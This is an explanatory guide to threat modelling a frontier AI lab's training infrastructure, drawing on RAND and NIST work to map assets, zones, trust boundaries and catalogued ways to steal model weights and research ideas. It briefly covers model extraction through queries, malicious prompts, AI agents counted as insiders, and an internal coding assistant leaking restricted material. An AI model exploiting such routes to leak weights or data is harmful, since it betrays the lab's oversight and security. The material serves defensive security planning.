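# Threat modelling for AI training infrastructure: mapping a frontier lab's attack surface and judging which attacks are plausible

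## Threat modelling and how a frontier model is trained

Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could harm a system and deciding what to do about it. Engineers at Microsoft developed many of its standard tools around 2000 to catch design flaws before customers ran the software. The method also works outside software, for example for a bank, a hospital or a frontier lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day).

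A frontier lab's training infrastructure consists of the data, code, computers, networks, buildings, suppliers and staff it uses to make a model. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that the model learns. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, says they are worth stealing because training takes so much computing power, data and expertise. It cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief with a copy of the weights needs only knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, and the computing power to run it, which costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand word-pieces. An intruder might instead want to alter a model during training or stall the run.

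### The four questions

Most modern threat modelling uses four questions: What is the team working on? What can go wrong? What will the team do about it? Did it do a good job? Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, is particular about their wording and says in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) that they took shape between 2006 and 2014.

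He asks what people are "working on" rather than "building" because "building" would cover the whole system, including old parts that are hard to change. That narrower scope suits a software team with a deadline, but it suits someone assessing a whole lab less well, since an attacker can come in through a part that nobody has revised for years. The assessor can still divide the job into pieces, such as a newly leased site this month and the data pipeline the next.

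"What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, so that an executive and an engineer can both answer it without first arguing about what counts as a threat. The third question has four kinds of answer: reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Shostack's example of elimination is a sign-up form that collects pictures of identity documents. If the company never looks at the pictures again, it should stop collecting them rather than guard them. Similarly, a lab could delete old copies of a model that it no longer uses.

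The last question is the hardest. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, asks whether the job was "good enough", which lowers the bar for beginners. Shostack's reservation is that "good enough" is hard to assess. Hernan, Lambert and other Microsoft engineers concede in *Threat Modeling* that the field has no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality. Even a good threat model goes out of date. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* for federal agencies that every assessment has a limited life because systems and threats keep changing.

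### The vocabulary, in a bakery

A bakery is famous for one loaf. The recipe is in a notebook in the back office, and the owner keeps a photograph of the page on her phone.

The recipe is an asset, something whose theft, alteration or loss would do harm. Each of these harms corresponds to one of the three aims of security. Confidentiality fails if a rival reads the page, integrity fails if someone secretly doubles the salt, and availability fails if the notebook is missing when the baking starts. These aims can conflict. For example, the photograph on the phone makes the recipe more available but less confidential.

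The bakery's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter, take something out or change something, which is close to the definition in NIST's *attack surface* glossary entry. It includes the front door, the back door, the delivery hatch, the phone and every employee. An attack vector is a technique that brings the attacker closer to the asset, such as picking a lock or bribing a baker. An attack path is several vectors in a row, such as posing as a delivery driver, getting into the kitchen, slipping into the office and photographing the page. A vulnerability is a weakness in this particular bakery, such as a back door that doesn't latch in damp weather.

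The counter between the shop and the kitchen is a trust boundary, where people, data or commands pass between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees. Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the exercise, because trust depends on the task. For example, you might trust a mechanic to work on your car but not on your teeth.

### A checklist and a tree

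STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* traces it to a paper that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg circulated inside Microsoft in April 1999. Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes it as a finer-grained version of confidentiality, integrity and availability, seen from the attacker's side.

| Threat | What it breaks | At the bakery |
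|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: knowing who someone is | A stranger wears the flour supplier's jacket |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the salt in the recipe |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: being able to show who did what | An employee copies the page and can deny it, because nobody records who enters the office |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A rival reads the page |
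| Denial of service | Availability | The notebook vanishes before the Saturday bake |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: limits on what each person may do | The weekend cashier gets hold of the office key |

To use STRIDE, Hernan and colleagues draw the system as a diagram of data stores, data flows, running programs and outside parties, then go through the diagram piece by piece. Stored data and data in motion face tampering, disclosure and denial of service. A running program faces all six threats. An outside party could pose as someone else or later deny what it did. Working from this checklist makes an analyst less likely to miss a threat. STRIDE doesn't rank the threats, and its categories overlap, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges. A more serious limit is that checking each component separately doesn't show that the whole system is safe, because new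 threats often appear only when the components are combined.

Attack trees work backwards from the attacker's goal. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the goal at the top and breaks it down into the steps that would reach it. Where branches are alternatives (OR), the attacker picks the cheapest, and where they are all required (AND), the attacker has to pay for every one. Suppose a rival wants to steal a bakery's recipe. Bribing a baker costs £5,000, while a burglary costs £800, made up of £200 to get through the back door and £600 to open the office cabinet, so the rival would choose burglary. If the owner then buys a cabinet that would cost a burglar £7,000 to open, burglary rises to £7,200 and the rival switches to bribery. The new cabinet adds £6,400 to the cost of burglary but only £4,200 to the cost of the cheapest theft.

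The same thing happens in Schneier's own example, a safe. Raising the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000 raises the cost of the cheapest attack only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to threats. Attack trees help with this sort of comparison and show where money is being spent on the wrong branch. Schneier applies one to an email encryption program and finds that the much-debated length of the encryption key hardly matters compared with easier attacks, such as recording what the user types. But a tree contains only the attacks somebody thought of, and the figures at the ends of its branches need research. Schneier suggests passing the tree to other people, possibly over several months, to find what is missing.

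### From raw text to a released model

Both aids need a picture of the system first. The NIST draft *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) builds the threat model around selected data, which suits a lab because its most valuable product is a file. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends going through a frontier model's development phase by phase.

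Small teams that publish their methods describe the phases of training in useful detail. A frontier lab probably follows the same order, but at a much larger scale. The ledger in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) adds up to about 53,000 GPU-hours for the released model, or about six years of work for a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the computation in training. RAND cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

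A training run begins with data. Labs scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND notes, so outsiders have handled it before the lab does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline for one training stage in which software sorts web pages and academic papers by subject and quality, and a language model cleans up the text. A generator then turns the selected material into new training examples. Independent checks, including other language models acting as judges, determine whether each example is accepted, sent back for repair or dropped. Other AI models therefore handle the data as well as people. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) credits seven people with acquiring the data for its base model and one with deciding the pre-training mixture. For public text, integrity is usually a bigger concern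 than confidentiality, though the choice of sources and the filtering recipe may be secret.

Pre-training comes next and is usually the longest phase. The model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and its weights are adjusted after each batch. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a small research run that used 64 GPUs and took 100,000 steps of about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) each, for roughly 210 billion tokens in all. During this phase the weights sit in the memory of a cluster, a large group of linked computers that works as one machine. Engineers, the cluster's management software and suppliers' products all interact with the model here. The Indic project, for example, used Nvidia's chips and training software. The same four people tuned the cluster, ran the training and did the emergency debugging for the German and English model. A frontier lab will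 have many more people, but whoever has to fix a stalled run in the middle of the night still needs wide access quickly.

The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights. Checkpoints let a team recover from a crash. *EngGPT2* (2026) also saved several during one stage of training and used them for evaluation and as starting points for later tuning. An attacker could steal any checkpoint, and a late one may be nearly as good as the finished model. The example lab, an invented company, has 1,500 staff, 200 of whom can read the weights. It owns one cluster and leases a second site. Each checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes, so if the lab keeps twenty, it has 40 terabytes of models in storage. Protecting only the final version would leave the other nineteen unprotected.

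The base model that comes out of pre-training isn't yet much of an assistant. Many teams add a stage called mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically with more specialised data such as code and mathematics. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, often on a dataset orders of magnitude smaller than the one used in pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, one post-training method, the model learns from example conversations. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), another company's model, mostly Google's Gemma 4, wrote the assistant's replies in the generated conversations. In reinforcement learning, another method, the model tries things and training rewards the better attempts. The Indic project's released reinforcement-learning run took 763 GPU-hours, compared with about 25,000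 for the project's largest phase. The project's ledger leaves out tests, discarded runs and experimental branches, which matter to a threat modeller because they may have left behind copies of the model.

Evaluation runs alongside training. Testers query checkpoints, compare their scores and choose the best. The Agaram team tried several fine-tuning runs and released the version from step 700 of one of them. The test questions also need protecting, because a model that has trained on them gets an inflated score. *Closing the Loop* removed any training document that shared a thirteen-item run of text with a test example. Testers, some of them perhaps from outside the company, mostly need to send the model questions and read the answers. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require free access to read the full weights, so a defender can restrict that access.

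A lab can release a model by publishing its weights or by selling access to it. Once the weights are published, the lab has no further reason to guard copies of them. If the lab sells access, it keeps the weights on servers and customers send requests over the internet, so operations staff, the cloud provider and the public all come into contact with the system. RAND expects customers to need the model online at almost all times, which limits how far the lab can isolate it.

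Ee and colleagues concede that going phase by phase can miss threats that cut across all the phases, and a lab faces many of these. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, written when GPT-3 was a leading model, point out that the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some degree of access to the models they worked on. A malicious browser add-on on one of those laptops, or someone who talks the help desk into resetting a password, could steal source code in any phase.

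### Possible route, actual vulnerability, likely attack

A map of the system makes it easy to list many ways in. Judging which of them should worry a particular lab requires separating three claims that people often confuse. A possible route means that the technique can work somewhere. An actual vulnerability means that it would work at this lab. A likely attack means that a given attacker both could and would use it. For example, burglars do pick locks, but the bakery may not have a lock they could pick, and the rival across the road may not be willing to hire a burglar.

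NIST gives an example in which the first claim holds but the second fails. SQL injection, which sends unauthorised commands to a database, is a familiar attack, but an organisation with no database management system isn't vulnerable to it. NIST bases the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, and combines the chance that someone starts the attack with the chance that it does harm.

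Public sources document possible attack routes well. RAND catalogued ways to steal model weights and searched for real-world examples of each technique. Where the public record fell short, it relied on expert testimony or on a majority view that a new technique was likely to arrive. RAND then scored each technique for different attackers, combining whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only commonly available security. A high score is therefore a reason to check whether a given lab has the weakness, but it is not evidence that the lab does.

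Actual vulnerability depends on settings, logs and habits inside the company, and RAND accepts that labs hold security information they can't responsibly publish. It is even harder to judge which attacks are likely. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that nobody is trying. The likely attacks also change as attackers respond to defences, which NIST calls threat shifting. The bakery's rival did this when the new cabinet arrived.

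This applies to bribery at the example lab. People are already known to sell their employers' secrets. Two hundred employees can read the weights, but whether one of them could take 2 terabytes unnoticed depends on export limits and monitoring that an outsider can't see. An intelligence service might know whether anyone is looking for an employee to bribe, but the lab itself might not.

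## Listing the assets and drawing where they sit

Whether a bribed employee could steal the example lab's weights depends on where the weights are and what barriers separate them from the outside world. An assessor therefore begins by listing what the lab needs to protect and drawing where each item sits.

The example lab pre-trains its models on the cluster it owns. It does post-training and answers customers' requests at the leased site, which another company runs. That company also owns the machines there and employs the technicians who repair them. A private fibre line joins the two sites. All 1,500 staff have laptops, and the lab keeps twenty of its 2-terabyte checkpoints.

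### The list

| Asset | Main worry | Where it sits at the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Theft | Twenty checkpoints in storage, the memory of the chips at both sites, researchers' working copies |
| Algorithmic insights: techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper | Theft, or a careless remark | Code, design documents, chat messages, slides, people's heads |
| Training data | Tampering with public text, theft of licensed or private data | Storage at both sites, the data team's working folders, suppliers' systems |
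| Code | Theft and tampering | The code repository, engineers' laptops, both sites |
| Integrity of the model | Secret alteration | Anywhere that someone can change the data, the code or the weights |
| The running cluster | Interruption | Machines, networks, power and cooling |

The last two rows are easy to forget because they aren't files. Because integrity is on the list, an assessor has to ask who can change the weights as well as who can read them, and these may be different people. A tester who only sends the model questions can do neither. An engineer who fixes a stalled run can probably do both, and someone on the data team can alter the model by changing the training data, without opening a checkpoint.

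Encryption keys, administrators' passwords and logs of who opened what belong on the list only because they protect other assets. RAND treats access to any code or settings file that affects security as sensitive, alongside direct access to the weights.

One row in the asset list can also cover many places. RAND considered five settings in which a lab has to protect its weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, service to the public, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. The example lab has all but the last. Each setting needs its own entry because different people and machines handle the model there.

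### Why RAND starts with the weights

RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft of model weights. It leaves out theft of the architecture, training data and source code, as well as attacks on integrity or availability.

Stealing the weights poses a bigger risk than stealing the training data or code, because the thief doesn't have to pay for a training run. RAND thinks the thief might even be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

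The other reason is that weights are easier to protect than an architecture. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it, including those looking for improvements and those making the model run faster. The weights are an enormous file that few people need to read in full.

These are good reasons for a lab to spend money on protecting the weights first, but they don't show that the weights are the asset it is most likely to lose. If anything, the other assets are more likely to be lost, since part of RAND's case is that they leak more easily.

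RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The example lab's 200 is above the stricter limit. To ease the conflict, RAND proposes giving researchers software that lets them use the weights but not copy them. An assessor should therefore record how many people can use each copy and how many can take it away.

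### How much protection size gives

Two terabytes is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A copy that size would take about 18.5 days to leave the building over a 10-megabit-per-second connection and about 4.4 hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

| What leaves | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint (2 terabytes) | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| All twenty checkpoints (40 terabytes) | About a year | 3.7 days |
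| A written description of a method (10 kilobytes) | 8 thousandths of a second | Less than a ten-thousandth of a second |

A security team has more than two weeks to notice a steady flow of data to an unusual destination on the slower connection, but less than four and a half hours on the faster one. The faster transfer could start and finish overnight.

Whether a speed limit on outgoing data is practical depends on which exit it covers. If an answer to a customer takes up 5 kilobytes, a limit of 10 megabits a second allows 250 answers a second, which might be enough for a small service but not for a popular one. The same limit would be impractical on the fibre line between the two sites, because each new checkpoint would take 18.5 days to reach the leased site. The lab therefore needs at least one fast route for whole copies of its model, and the drawing should show that route in red.

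RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed that work. They may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different exits.

A thief may not need all 2 terabytes, since a copy that stores each number less precisely is smaller and may still work well. A copy half the size takes half as long to transfer, so a careful assessor calculates the transfer time for the smallest copy worth stealing. This calculation covers only theft over the network. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the lab also needs locked server rooms and controls on removable drives.

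None of this protects the description in the bottom row of the table, which is ten kilobytes, or roughly 1,700 words of plain text. A limit of about half a megabit a second would make stealing a checkpoint take a year, but the description would still get out in about a sixth of a second. Someone could also read it twice and remember what it says, without sending anything over the network.

### What exposes an insight

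Two years after its study of model weights, RAND published a companion report on research ideas, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It draws on the literature and on a workshop and follow-up discussions with twenty experts. The report defines insights as new ways to train a model, improve it after training, or run it better or more cheaply. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

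They judge an insight's exposure by four properties. Suppose the example lab has found a better way to filter web text and written it up in that 10-kilobyte description.

All else being equal, a larger asset is harder to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast ideas that someone can explain in a few sentences with a custom training system that needs tens of thousands of lines of code. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a cross-industry group working on defences against top-priority state attacks, made the same point in the talk *Security* about algorithmic secrets, which can be as short as a couple of lines of code.

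Access means the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. The filter's inventors know it, and so do the engineers who run it every day and whoever fixes it when those engineers are away. Medium means where the insight is held, which determines how someone could get it. The filter is in the code repository, in a design document, on a slide shown to an executive and in several people's memories. Observability means how much an outsider can work out from the finished product. Customers probably couldn't detect the filter, whereas the idea of a model that reasons at length before it answers was easy to notice and copy.

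Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two properties that affect how much a thief would want the insight. Transferability is how easily it works on other models, chips or tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else finds it independently. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that average rate, a trick that halves the computing power needed for training is worth about eight months of the field's ordinary progress. That is a lot to a rival a few months behind, but the trick won't be worth keeping secret for a decade.

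Stolen weights are usable as soon as the thief has machines to run them on. A stolen insight is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to use it, though they could sell it to someone who has them. To that buyer, it can be worth more than any single model because it improves every later one. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. Anyone who obtained the method before publication would not have gained a model, but they could have made every language model they trained much more useful.

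Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't count on protecting only a few obvious assets. For example, the transformer's attention mechanism, which most of today's language models rely on, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

The same insight often exists in several forms at once, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't match particular defences to particular kinds of insight. The asset list needs a separate entry for each form of the filter, because encrypting the design document doesn't protect the same information on a slide.

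### The four zones

The most useful public starting point for the drawing is *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which divides an AI data centre's computing environment into four zones. NIST published it in July 2026 as a draft, SP 800-239, and asked for comments by 25 September.

The computing zone consists of servers containing accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. Very fast links join the chips within a rack, and another fast network joins the racks. The storage zone holds raw data, prepared data and checkpoints. Much of it is object storage, which keeps each item as a labelled unit and offers only two basic operations, storing and retrieving objects. The access zone connects to the outside world. Staff and administrators log in there, a gateway receives customers' requests, and transfer machines move datasets in and out. Administrators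 run everything else from the management zone, which holds the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, the system that tracks identities, and the tools to configure and monitor the equipment.

An assessor can test the drawing by following some work across it. At the example lab, new text comes in through a transfer machine and goes to storage. The computing zone reads it in large batches, its chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and it periodically writes a checkpoint back to storage. An engineer's commands come from a laptop through the access zone. The scheduler decides which machines will do the work, and readings on temperature, power and errors flow back to the management zone. When pre-training ends, a checkpoint goes down the fibre line to the leased site. After post-training there, customers' questions and the model's answers pass through the gateway. Each of these movements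 is an arrow on the drawing, which someone using STRIDE would check for tampering, disclosure and denial of service.

Guo and Tomlinson took the zones from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers. An AI data centre looks similar to a supercomputing facility but differs in ways that affect how to defend it.

A supercomputer's access zone mostly serves researchers with accounts, whereas an AI data centre's may answer requests from the public and exchange data with outside systems all day. Hardware failures are also more visible in an AI data centre. Guo and Tomlinson say that they occur daily and sometimes hourly at this scale, and that one failed machine can set off a chain of faults that halts a run of several weeks. Repairs and restarts are therefore routine, and an intruder's activity can blend in with them. The software is a fast-changing mix of proprietary and open-source packages,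 and several customers may share the same chips.

The heaviest traffic in AI training runs between machines inside the data centre, so defences at the perimeter miss most of it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank report comparing common security standards with the needs of AI training, points out that conventional defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving the building. Inspecting all the internal traffic as it passes may be infeasible.

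Guo and Tomlinson list their threats by type, but most of them belong to a particular part of the drawing. In the access zone, attackers can flood the gateway with requests that take a lot of computation to answer, trick the model with malicious prompts, or question it at length to train an imitation. In the computing zone, a program might escape the compartment meant to contain it, or one customer might find remnants of another's data in a chip's memory. Defective chips can also make calculation errors without reporting them, so not every corrupted result is caused by an attacker. In storage, the threats are theft and poisoned data. Someone could also intercept traffic on a line between sites.

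Insiders don't fit neatly in any one zone. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders, because an agent that writes code or runs experiments has its own access. The example lab's drawing should show the agents' accounts as well as the 1,500 human accounts.

Guo and Tomlinson place firmware among the most significant threats, but they don't otherwise rank the items or estimate how often they occur. An assessor can use the list to decide where to look, but not what to fix first.

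### The computers inside the servers

Firmware is the built-in software that starts hardware and controls it at the lowest level. Motherboards, network cards, accelerators and storage controllers all contain it. It runs beneath the operating system, so it can bypass many of the usual security tools, and reinstalling the operating system does not remove it.

A server's circuit board also carries a second, smaller computer called the baseboard management controller, which administrators use to monitor, restart and repair the server remotely. The controller works independently of the server's operating system and connects to the management zone over a separate network. It can change start-up settings and install new firmware. Guo and Tomlinson note that researchers have found controllers that leak passwords, allow full remote access through insecure connections or give an intruder a way into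 the server.

A common mistake is to draw only the servers and the main network. This leaves out an additional computer for each server and the network that joins those computers.

The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a break-in at this level can spread across a whole cluster. It recommends treating the management systems as "Tier-0", a label for systems that control everything else and so need the strictest protection. This means separating the management network, restricting the routes to the controllers, monitoring them where possible and vetting firmware suppliers.

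The leased site makes this harder. Guo and Tomlinson say that attacks on start-up firmware become feasible once an attacker has compromised a management controller or gained full access to a physical server by renting the whole machine. If the site's operator rents out entire machines, the example lab may be using a server that a previous customer controlled. Wiping the disks between customers wouldn't remove anything that customer had hidden in the firmware. The lab needs to know what the operator checks before handing over a machine.

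### What the zones leave out

Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, the buildings, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort, so an assessor who copied only the four zones would leave all of these off the map. They do briefly describe threats from suppliers and insiders.

The example lab's drawing should show the fence, doors, loading bay and guards around each site. The power and cooling controls go next to the computing zone, because someone who can switch off the cooling can stop a training run without accessing any files. Suppliers go at the edge, with arrows for chips, spare parts, firmware updates, software packages and data. The drawing should also include employees, contractors, cleaners and the leased site's technicians.

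There should also be a box for the office. The access zone in Guo and Tomlinson's scheme connects to the organisation's wider network, which is outside the four zones. That network includes the laptops, email, chat, shared documents and video calls where much of the lab's research happens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point to homes, coworking spaces, conferences and trips, where physical security is weaker than on the lab's premises. The office is mainly a way in to the weights, but it is one of the places where the filtering method sits, so an intruder who wants the method may not need to go any further.

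A lab can't get the complete drawing from an existing standard. Guo and Tomlinson say that there are no established standards specifically for the security of AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing standards that companies already use, including NIST's catalogue of controls and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. It finds that they remain sound for the environments they were written for but weren't designed for AI training. One gap is that they don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, so a company could follow such a standard conscientiously and still treat its checkpoint store as ordinary backup.

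It suggests starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and writing down where a training cluster needs something different, which seems more practical than waiting for a new standard. Its analysis is limited because it compares documents rather than inspecting labs. It also assumes a data centre with one owner and one user, which fits the example lab's own cluster but not the leased site.

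### Trust boundaries at the example lab

With everything on the page, the assessor marks the lines where trust changes.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Why trust changes there |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and access zone | Customers' requests, new data, software packages | Almost anyone can send something |
| Staff laptops and access zone | Logins, code, commands, results | Laptops travel, and their owners click on things |
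| Access zone and storage | Requests to read or write files | Permission to log in isn't permission to read the weights |
| Management zone and everything else | Settings, firmware, instructions to start and stop | One administrator can affect every machine |
| Owned cluster and leased site | Whole checkpoints | The lab fully controls only one end of the line |
| The lab's software and the operator's hardware | Weights in memory, repairs, discarded disks | Another company owns the machines |
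| Building systems and computers | Power, cooling, sensor readings | Different staff run them, often with different security habits |

The boundary between the lab's software and the operator's hardware is the strangest to draw because it runs through each machine at the leased site. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" among the parties to such an arrangement. The lab wants to keep its weights safe from the operator, the operator wants to protect its equipment from the lab's code, and the customers don't want the lab or the operator to misuse their data.

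Confidential computing is meant to help with this by processing data inside a protected part of the chip, where even the operator can't read it. RAND thought in mid-2024 that it would be a major improvement for weights but wasn't yet ready for production. Two years later, Guo and Tomlinson describe significant advances. The drawing depends on whether the example lab's leased machines support confidential computing and whether anyone has switched it on.

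The most important thing to establish at the laptop boundary is which assets are already on laptops. RAND's benchmark for the second of its five levels of defence requires a lab to keep weights only on servers. In May 2025 Thiergart said that labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. She was speaking from her contact with the companies and didn't name any or give figures, so her remark is a reason to check for the practice but doesn't show whether any particular lab follows it. If even one of the example lab's 200 people with access has a checkpoint on a laptop, an intruder can take it without attacking the data centre.

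Boundaries also depend on the task. The example lab may trust an engineer to restart a failed run but not to copy a checkpoint to an outside address, and a single boundary labelled "staff" would hide that difference.

### How maps go wrong

The most common serious error in a drawing is probably leaving out a forgotten copy. RAND describes backups that the security team doesn't know about, checkpoints left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to keep only for a while. Suppose someone at the example lab copies a checkpoint to a spare disk at the leased site for a weekend experiment. The experiment fails, and the disk stays where it is. The lab now has twenty-one checkpoints, but its drawing shows only twenty. A thief who finds the extra one can take it without getting past the protections around the others.

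This has happened with other kinds of data. RAND mentions that attackers got into backups of Uber's user databases that the company kept in a separate, less secure environment. A lab can prevent staff from making such copies or regularly search its network for them. Asking staff to remember what they copied is much less reliable, particularly after they have left.

Drawings also go out of date. Technicians replace broken parts every day, schedulers move jobs between machines, and teams add storage when they urgently need it. Guo and Tomlinson criticise traditional audits for relying on snapshots of a system that keeps changing, and they call for automatic, continuous records instead. Both points apply to the map. An assessor can estimate roughly how out of date it is by picking ten machines in the server room and looking for them on the drawing, then picking ten on the drawing and looking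 for them in the room. If three are missing, there is little reason to trust the rest of the drawing.

Shared administration is harder to spot because the drawing may be accurate in everything it shows. The example lab could put its research machines and its main training run in separate boxes with no cable between them. If the same administrator account controls both, an attacker who steals that account can reach both without a cable. Experts told RAND about "break glass" access, which lets certain people reach sensitive information, such as all the relevant encryption keys, in an emergency or for administrative or compliance reasons. RAND is particularly concerned about this route because it bypasses many other defences. The people with this access may work in legal rather than technical departments, and RAND considers some of these departments easier to attack.

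AI tools can join boxes in a similar way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to the code might reveal restricted material to unauthorised users. For every pair of boxes, the assessor should ask which people, accounts and tools can reach into both. The boundary between two boxes offers no protection against someone who controls a person, account or tool with access to both.

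Finally, a documented boundary may not be enforced. RAND lists cases where an organisation sets a security policy but never implements it, or misconfigures a system. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, nearly as much as all of the example lab's checkpoints combined, because an access token allowed people to reach more files than intended. The data included passwords and backups of employees' workstations.

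In the example lab, the boundary most likely to exist only on paper is the one at the leased site. The lab's contract might forbid the operator's technicians from using the management controllers on the lab's servers. But if the technicians' ordinary passwords still work on those controllers, the contract gives the lab legal recourse and little other protection. The assessor should write next to each boundary on the drawing what enforces it and when someone last tried to cross it.

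## Listing the ways to steal weights and research ideas

For each boundary on the example lab's drawing, an assessor asks how someone might cross it. A catalogue of known techniques helps the assessor find attacks they might otherwise miss, because people tend to remember the ones they have dealt with themselves. A network engineer, for example, will probably think of stolen passwords before bribed cleaners. RAND's 2024 study lists 38 attack vectors for stealing weights, and its 2026 companion report lists 44 for stealing algorithmic insights.

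### How a technique gets onto the 2024 list

RAND collected suggestions from published work and from interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. It then looked for evidence that each technique had worked in a real attack on a digital system. Any one of three findings was enough to include it:

- RAND found public evidence of successful use.
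- Most of the experts who commented on the technique thought it was nascent but likely.
- Several experts said it had worked in real attacks that weren't public.

Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 vectors. RAND relied on the experts' majority view for several AI-specific techniques, and on their testimony for a few advanced ones that some states use. Readers can't check that testimony, but a list without it would omit some methods that the most capable attackers use. The public evidence comes mostly from banks, retailers, technology companies and governments rather than AI labs.

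A technique also had to directly help an attacker reach, access or take the weights. RAND left out training-data poisoning and prompts that trick a model without making it run code, because a thief is less likely to need them.

### The nine categories

| Category and number of vectors | What the attacker does, with an example | What the defender must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Makes a machine carry out the attacker's commands. The break-in at LastPass, a password manager company, began with media software on an employee's home computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. | Which programs lack updates, including those on home computers? |
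| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Uses someone else's login. In 2012 hackers got into Dropbox with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn. | What could someone do with one stolen login? |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Breaks the system that decides who gets in. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for websites' identities, issued false certificates and exposed hundreds of thousands of Iranians' Google accounts. | Whose keys and certificates does the lab rely on? |
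| Bypassing the security system (3) | Finds a route that the main protections don't cover. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the controls of their computer clusters on the internet without a password. | Which copies, settings and emergency logins escape the usual checks? |
| AI-specific vectors (5) | Attacks the software that trains and runs models, or learns about the weights from the model's answers. Researchers recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. | What could a customer learn from a very large number of questions? |
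| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Taps lines, picks up stray signals or reaches networks that have no internet connection. ESET, a security company, identified 17 families of malware that crossed such gaps on USB devices over 15 years. | What still goes in and out of the systems the lab thinks are isolated? |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Gets to the machine in person. Thieves posing as night cleaners put devices that record typing on computers at a London bank. | Who can be alone with a machine? |
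| Supply chain attacks (3) | Tampers with something the lab buys or downloads. In 2018 malicious code stayed in a popular software package for nearly two months and reached 8 million downloads. | Whose products run inside the lab, and which suppliers hold its data? |
| Human intelligence (5) | Persuades, pays, threatens or plants a person. Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited through her political views, spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade. | Who could hand over an asset, and what might make them do it? |

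The total of 38 doesn't measure danger, because the categories overlap and a different author could have divided the same attacks into 30 entries or 50. For example, RAND uses the break-in at the American retailer Target to illustrate both stolen credentials and supply chain attacks. The intruders broke into Target's heating and ventilation contractor, then used the contractor's access to Target's network.

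Some attacks are surprisingly cheap. RAND found a USB cable on sale for $180 that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and a $400-a-month phishing service that can get past multifactor authentication, the extra check that many companies add to a password. Zero-days are at the expensive end. They are software flaws that the vendor and the wider security community do not yet know of or have not yet fixed. RAND lists large-scale access to zero-days separately because it requires a different defence. Several layers of software defences may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty might get through every layer.

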